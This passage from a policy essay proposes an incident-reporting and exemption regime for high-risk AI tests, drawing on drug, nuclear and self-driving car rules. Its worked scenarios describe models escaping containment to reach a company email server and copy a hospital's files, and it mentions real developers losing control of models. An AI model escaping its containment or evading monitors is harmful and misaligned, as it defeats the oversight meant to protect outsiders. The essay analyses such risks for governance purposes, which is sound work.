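| Drug trials | Ship an unapproved drug to doctors who test it on people | Serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halts or terminates the trials, or the company withdraws |
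| Nuclear plants | Change the plant or run an experiment without prior approval, if the added risk stays below set limits | A summary of each change and experiment at least every 24 months; serious events separately and much sooner | The plan would cross a limit, so the company needs a licence amendment |
| Self-driving cars | Sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet a named safety standard | Serious crashes within five days, whether or not the vehicle is exempt | The exemption expires, usually after two years, or the regulator terminates it |

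A drug company normally needs FDA approval to ship a drug across state lines, but it must run human trials to win that approval. It therefore applies for an exemption, submitting its animal data and a trial plan. The trial may start 30 days later unless the FDA orders a hold, as it did for about 9% of the new applications it received in fiscal year 2013. The company must send urgent safety reports to the FDA and to every doctor testing the drug. Patients keep their right to sue for negligence, and a consent form may not include a waiver of that right.

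Researchers and companies testing drugs have sometimes overlooked warnings and sometimes reported too much. In 1993, five of the 15 patients in a trial of a hepatitis drug died. An FDA task force concluded that researchers had blamed warning signs in earlier trials on the patients' own illnesses, though a later Institute of Medicine panel defended the researchers' conduct. In 2015, FDA staff audited 160 urgent reports that companies had filed on cancer drugs and found only 22 informative. An AI developer could overlook a warning by recording each escape as a separate software fault, so the law should require developers to compare every new incident with earlier ones before dismissing it.

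The nuclear rule lets a plant's operator decide for itself whether an experiment needs approval. The operator must answer eight questions in writing. One is whether the experiment would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, and another is whether it could cause a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. If any answer is yes, the operator must first ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for approval.

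The San Onofre nuclear plant in California shows the danger of self-assessment. Its operator replaced the steam generators in 2010 and 2011 and judged that most of the work needed no prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others, and the plant never reopened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general later found that agency staff had missed opportunities to question the operator's assessment. A full review might also have missed the fault, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the forces on the tubes. But an AI developer knows less about how a new model will behave than an engineer knows about a steam generator, so an outsider should check the developer's assessment before a dangerous test begins.

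Two separate federal rules apply to self-driving cars. Under one, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can exempt a vehicle from standards written for human drivers, such as the requirement for mirrors. In 2020 it let the company Nuro make up to 5,000 delivery vehicles without mirrors over two years. Nuro made far fewer and later switched to licensing its software, so the exemption produced little evidence about safety.

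The other rule is a standing order, first issued in 2021, that requires companies to report crashes. It applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report if the system switched itself off just before impact. The version that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for serious crashes from one day to five. The order covers cars that need no exemption, which is most of them, and the agency publishes much of the data. In 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars, having learned of some through reports under the order and others from the public. It closed the inquiry the next year, after Waymo had recalled its software twice. Readers cannot tell from the reports which company is safest, because the reports do not include the number of miles driven.

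The most useful feature of the vehicle rules for a drafter is that the duty to report does not depend on the exemption. If developers had to report only exempt AI tests, they could avoid the duty by never applying for an exemption.

### An illustrative law

The following regime is an illustration that no legislature has proposed in this form. A frontier developer would need approval from a technical office before running a high-risk test, such as one that gives a model hacking tools and switches off its safeguards. It could skip the approval if it met these terms:

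1. **Registration.** At least 14 days before the test, the developer tells the office which model it will use, what the model may do and which systems it may reach. The office can object during that time.
2. **Containment.** The owner of every listed system has agreed in writing, someone outside the project has checked the barriers, and a monitor runs throughout.
3. **Near misses.** If the model gets past a barrier but harms nobody outside the company, the developer pauses the test and sends a confidential notice within 72 hours. The office may warn other developers without naming the source.
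4. **Harm to outsiders.** The developer warns the victims at once and reports to the office within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in danger or the model is still active. The office publishes a short account.
5. **Protection.** Nobody may use a timely report as evidence against the developer, and the state may not fine it for the failure it reported. The protection shrinks with each day of delay and ends at once if the developer conceals the failure or was reckless.
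6. **Victims' claims.** Victims keep every claim they had, and a court triples their damages if the developer concealed the failure.
7. **Expiry.** Each registration lasts 12 months. The exemption itself ends after four years unless the legislature renews it, but the duties to report continue.

Both 72-hour periods start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, whereas the SANDBOX Act's period starts when the harm occurs. The near-miss notice is based on an idea from aviation, that people report more when they need not fear punishment. Unlike the RISE Act, the regime gives the developer no defence against claims by people it injures.

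*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would also create a register, but it would list companies rather than tests. A large developer could not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. Officials would then know whom to call after an escape, but not that a dangerous test was about to start.

### The price of silence

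Suppose a model gets past a barrier and harms nobody. If the developer says nothing, it has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $50 million for concealment, so the expected cost of hiding the incident is 0.3 × 50 = $15 million. Reporting it would cost $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost business without a safe harbour, but only $3 million with one.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the near miss | $15 million |
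| Report it without protection | $20 million |
| Report it with protection | $3 million |

The developer therefore reports the near miss only if the law protects the report. To get the report without protection, a legislature would have to raise the penalty to about $67 million or the chance of detection to 40%. Even with protection, the law needs enforcement. If the chance of detection fell below 6%, the expected cost of hiding would be less than $3 million and the developer would stay silent.

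Protection also affects whether the developer looks for flaws. In the earlier example of a $2 million test, if a protected report costs the developer $3 million, the test is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10 − 3) − 2 = $1.4 million to it. Without protection, the developer would expect to pay $15 million for hiding a flaw, so the test would be worth −$1 million and the developer would not run it.

The protection shrinks gradually so that a developer that misses the deadline still has a reason to report. With the same numbers, if a developer lost all protection by missing the deadline by an hour, reporting would cost it $20 million and staying silent would be cheaper. If each day of delay instead adds $1 million to the cost of reporting, a late report remains worthwhile for 12 days.

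### Three escapes

In the first case, a model in a registered hacking test escapes its test machine and reaches the company's email server, where a monitor stops it after 40 minutes. The server was not on the list, so the developer pauses the test and sends a confidential notice. The office sees that another developer reported a fault in the same isolation software a month earlier, and it warns the rest of the industry. The first developer repairs the barrier, has an outsider check it and restarts the test. The public learns of the escape only as part of the yearly totals. Under SB 53 as it stands, the state would probably not have learned of the escape.

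In the second case, the model reaches the internet and copies a hospital's files, causing $30 million in damage. The developer must now warn the hospital, and the office will publish an account. If the publicity raises the cost of reporting from $3 million to $8 million, a developer that reports honestly loses $38 million, including the damages.

Without triple damages for concealment, hiding would cost 0.3 × (50 + 30) = $24 million, and the developer would stay silent. With them, hiding costs 0.3 × (50 + 90) = $42 million, so the developer reports. Leaving victims' claims untouched is fair to them, but it makes reporting expensive in the very cases where they most need to know. In this example, ordinary damages are enough to bring out reports of harm up to $10 million, and triple damages up to $70 million. For larger harms, the penalty for concealment would have to grow with the damage.

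Victims often notice an attack themselves, which raises the chance of detection. Hugging Face, for instance, detected its own intruder. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI then disclosed the attack to Europe's AI Office and the public. With a 60% chance of detection, hiding the hospital's loss would cost $48 million even without triple damages.

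In the third case, a model escapes within the company, and the manager in charge records it as a network fault, deletes the log and keeps testing. An employee tells the office four months later. The company pays $50 million instead of $3 million and must seek approval for every high-risk test from then on. If the model had also harmed the hospital, the company would have paid $140 million instead of $38 million.

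The company may reply that its directors knew nothing. The reporting period should therefore start when anyone responsible for the test has enough facts to form a reasonable belief. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping bad news from its lawyers. The employee who came forward also needs protection from dismissal, because the assumed 30% chance of detection depends largely on such people.

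### Regulators who grant favours

An office that grants exemptions can become too friendly with the companies that use them. Its staff will want the programme to look successful and may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI and Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these moves is evidence of misconduct, and the last brings scarce expertise into government. But a law that relies on so few people needs rules about when an official may join a company they supervised.

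The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the problem. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the head of Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether private verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. Congress could extend that review to the officials who grant exemptions. In the illustrative regime, one team should register tests and another investigate failures, so that nobody judges the results of a test they permitted. The expiry date also helps, because supporters would have to justify the programme with four years of incident data. Companies would also know when to lobby, which is a reason to publish the data well before that date.

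### Large firms and small ones

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that large firms absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors do. This objection has some force even against a law that covers only frontier developers. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million a year and 10% if it earns $50 million, roughly where the FRONTIER Act's middle tier begins.

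The office can reduce the disadvantage by offering standard containment terms that any developer may adopt, so that a small laboratory doesn't have to negotiate its own, and by setting fees in proportion to each developer's spending on AI. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers pay for its register but does not specify how to divide the cost among them. Neither measure would justify exempting a small developer from containment, because a small company's model can harm a hospital as much as a large company's can.

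### State and federal rules

If only one state adopts the regime, the protection may be worth little. California can stop its own officials from using a report in court, but it has no power over a federal prosecutor and may not be able to bind a court in New York. A developer that fears federal or out-of-state cases will still expect a report to cost closer to $20 million than $3 million. The case for a uniform national rule is therefore stronger for report protection than for the rest of the regime. Congress already set such a rule for cyberattack reports in CIRCIA, which restricts both state and federal regulators.

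The duties don't need to be the same in every state. Under ARI's plan, compliance with the federal rules would satisfy any state rule that is equivalent or less demanding, and states could still require more. A federal exemption from approval is harder to reconcile with state law, because a state might forbid a test that the federal office had registered. The statute should say that registration waives only the federal approval. A developer would then have to follow the stricter state rule or run the test elsewhere, which is inconvenient but predictable.

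### When a report reveals an emergency

The office in the illustrative regime could act on some of the reports it receives, because it can suspend the registration of an unsafe test, as the FDA can halt a drug trial. It doesn't need to prove that a catastrophe is close. But a suspension would not stop a model that customers already use or that the developer uses for ordinary work.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience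 would be a crime.

This power is strong but hard to trigger. The government probably could not have proved an imminent catastrophic risk on the day Hugging Face found its intruder. Only the verifiers of the very largest developers would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. An incident report from a smaller developer would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass it on. One added sentence could require the Under Secretary to send the Secretary any report of a model that is still active outside its developer's control.

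The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create a second emergency power in a different department. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). But under the FRONTIER Act, an order from the Secretary of Commerce would be the only federal means of restricting a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer might have to ask a court which department to obey. The duty to build a working off switch is worth having under either bill, because an order to stop a model is useless if the developer cannot carry it out.

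ARI would have a court review emergency orders sooner. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force until the court made an expedited ruling, and the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This protects developers from a vague or political order better than a 45-day provisional period does. ARI is already concerned about such orders. In August it wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, although an executive order in June had expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

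### Amodei's case for a brake

Some people think no combination of reports and exemptions is enough, because a regulator has to be able to stop dangerous work before anything goes wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this position on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

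Under Amodei's proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess a frontier model when they start to train it, start to use it internally, or release it. Government agencies or licensed firms would then test it, and regulators could block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency could also stop a developer from training or deploying models above a certain capability level until the developer's safety measures had improved to match. Amodei did not propose specific levels.

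The speed limit would apply when a developer had built a much more capable model. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use that model to develop the next generation, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported, and has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI, Amodei described the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

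The proposal goes beyond Anthropic's position earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned against overly broad regulatory power. A power over deployment would not have covered the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, whereas a power over training and internal use would have, if a regulator had known enough to use it. This broader power therefore depends on the reports that the illustrative regime would produce, and the power and the reporting regime are easier to defend together than separately.

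Amodei's speed limit also exempts safety work, which could continue during the wait, so developers would have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. The distinction is often unclear. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A drafter could require developers to register each exempt project, log what the model did and let an embedded evaluator read the log.

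The Blaze's writer objected to Amodei's earlier essay, arguing that governments should not dictate how fast innovators can work and that past warnings had proved exaggerated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's direction but doubts that risk reports and audits will have much force, because a company can write a report that satisfies only the letter of the law. Mowshowitz adds that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. That is a reason to write the evaluators' access into the statute instead of relying on each company's promise.

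Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban "superintelligence". Casar told followers, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A summary of their bill defines the term to include systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Models already do so on many tasks, so the bill would have to specify which tasks count and how many.

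Supporters of a ban and supporters of reporting disagree mainly about whether the first truly serious failure will be survivable. Aviation and medicine became safer by learning from accidents, but that method fails if one accident is irreversible. Nobody can settle the question from the incidents of 2026, which did limited damage. But in those incidents developers lost control of models they thought they had contained, so a law that relies on reports should include a brake for cases where waiting for evidence would be reckless.

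The president would probably veto a bill that put a strong brake on AI development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, but he sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that much support. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January, wants a law to go further. Under her principles, as described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a federal institute would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Developers would also have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

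### The view that even disclosure goes too far

Other opponents object to the duty to disclose itself. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much like SB 53. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots, so the White House may not have been objecting only to disclosure about catastrophic risk.

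The legal version of this objection is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. President Trump's order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may violate the Constitution by compelling disclosures. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that the review could affect. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court found that the reports would have forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

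Courts are more tolerant of duties to disclose plain facts about a product than duties to disclose opinions. Most incident reports consist of facts, such as whether a model reached an outside computer on 9 July. A safety framework is more open to legal challenge, because it may have to explain how much risk the company considers acceptable. A drafter can make a challenge less likely by requiring the company to disclose tests, results, thresholds and actions, and to send any explanation of its judgement to the regulator in confidence.

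The statute should also specify which provisions survive if a court strikes down part of it. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on this. If a court found its publication duties unconstitutional, its ban on new state rules could remain in force, and neither the federal government nor the states would require the disclosures. The preemption clause should lapse for any subject on which a court strikes down the federal duty, and an exemption from approval should lapse if the reporting duty attached to it does.
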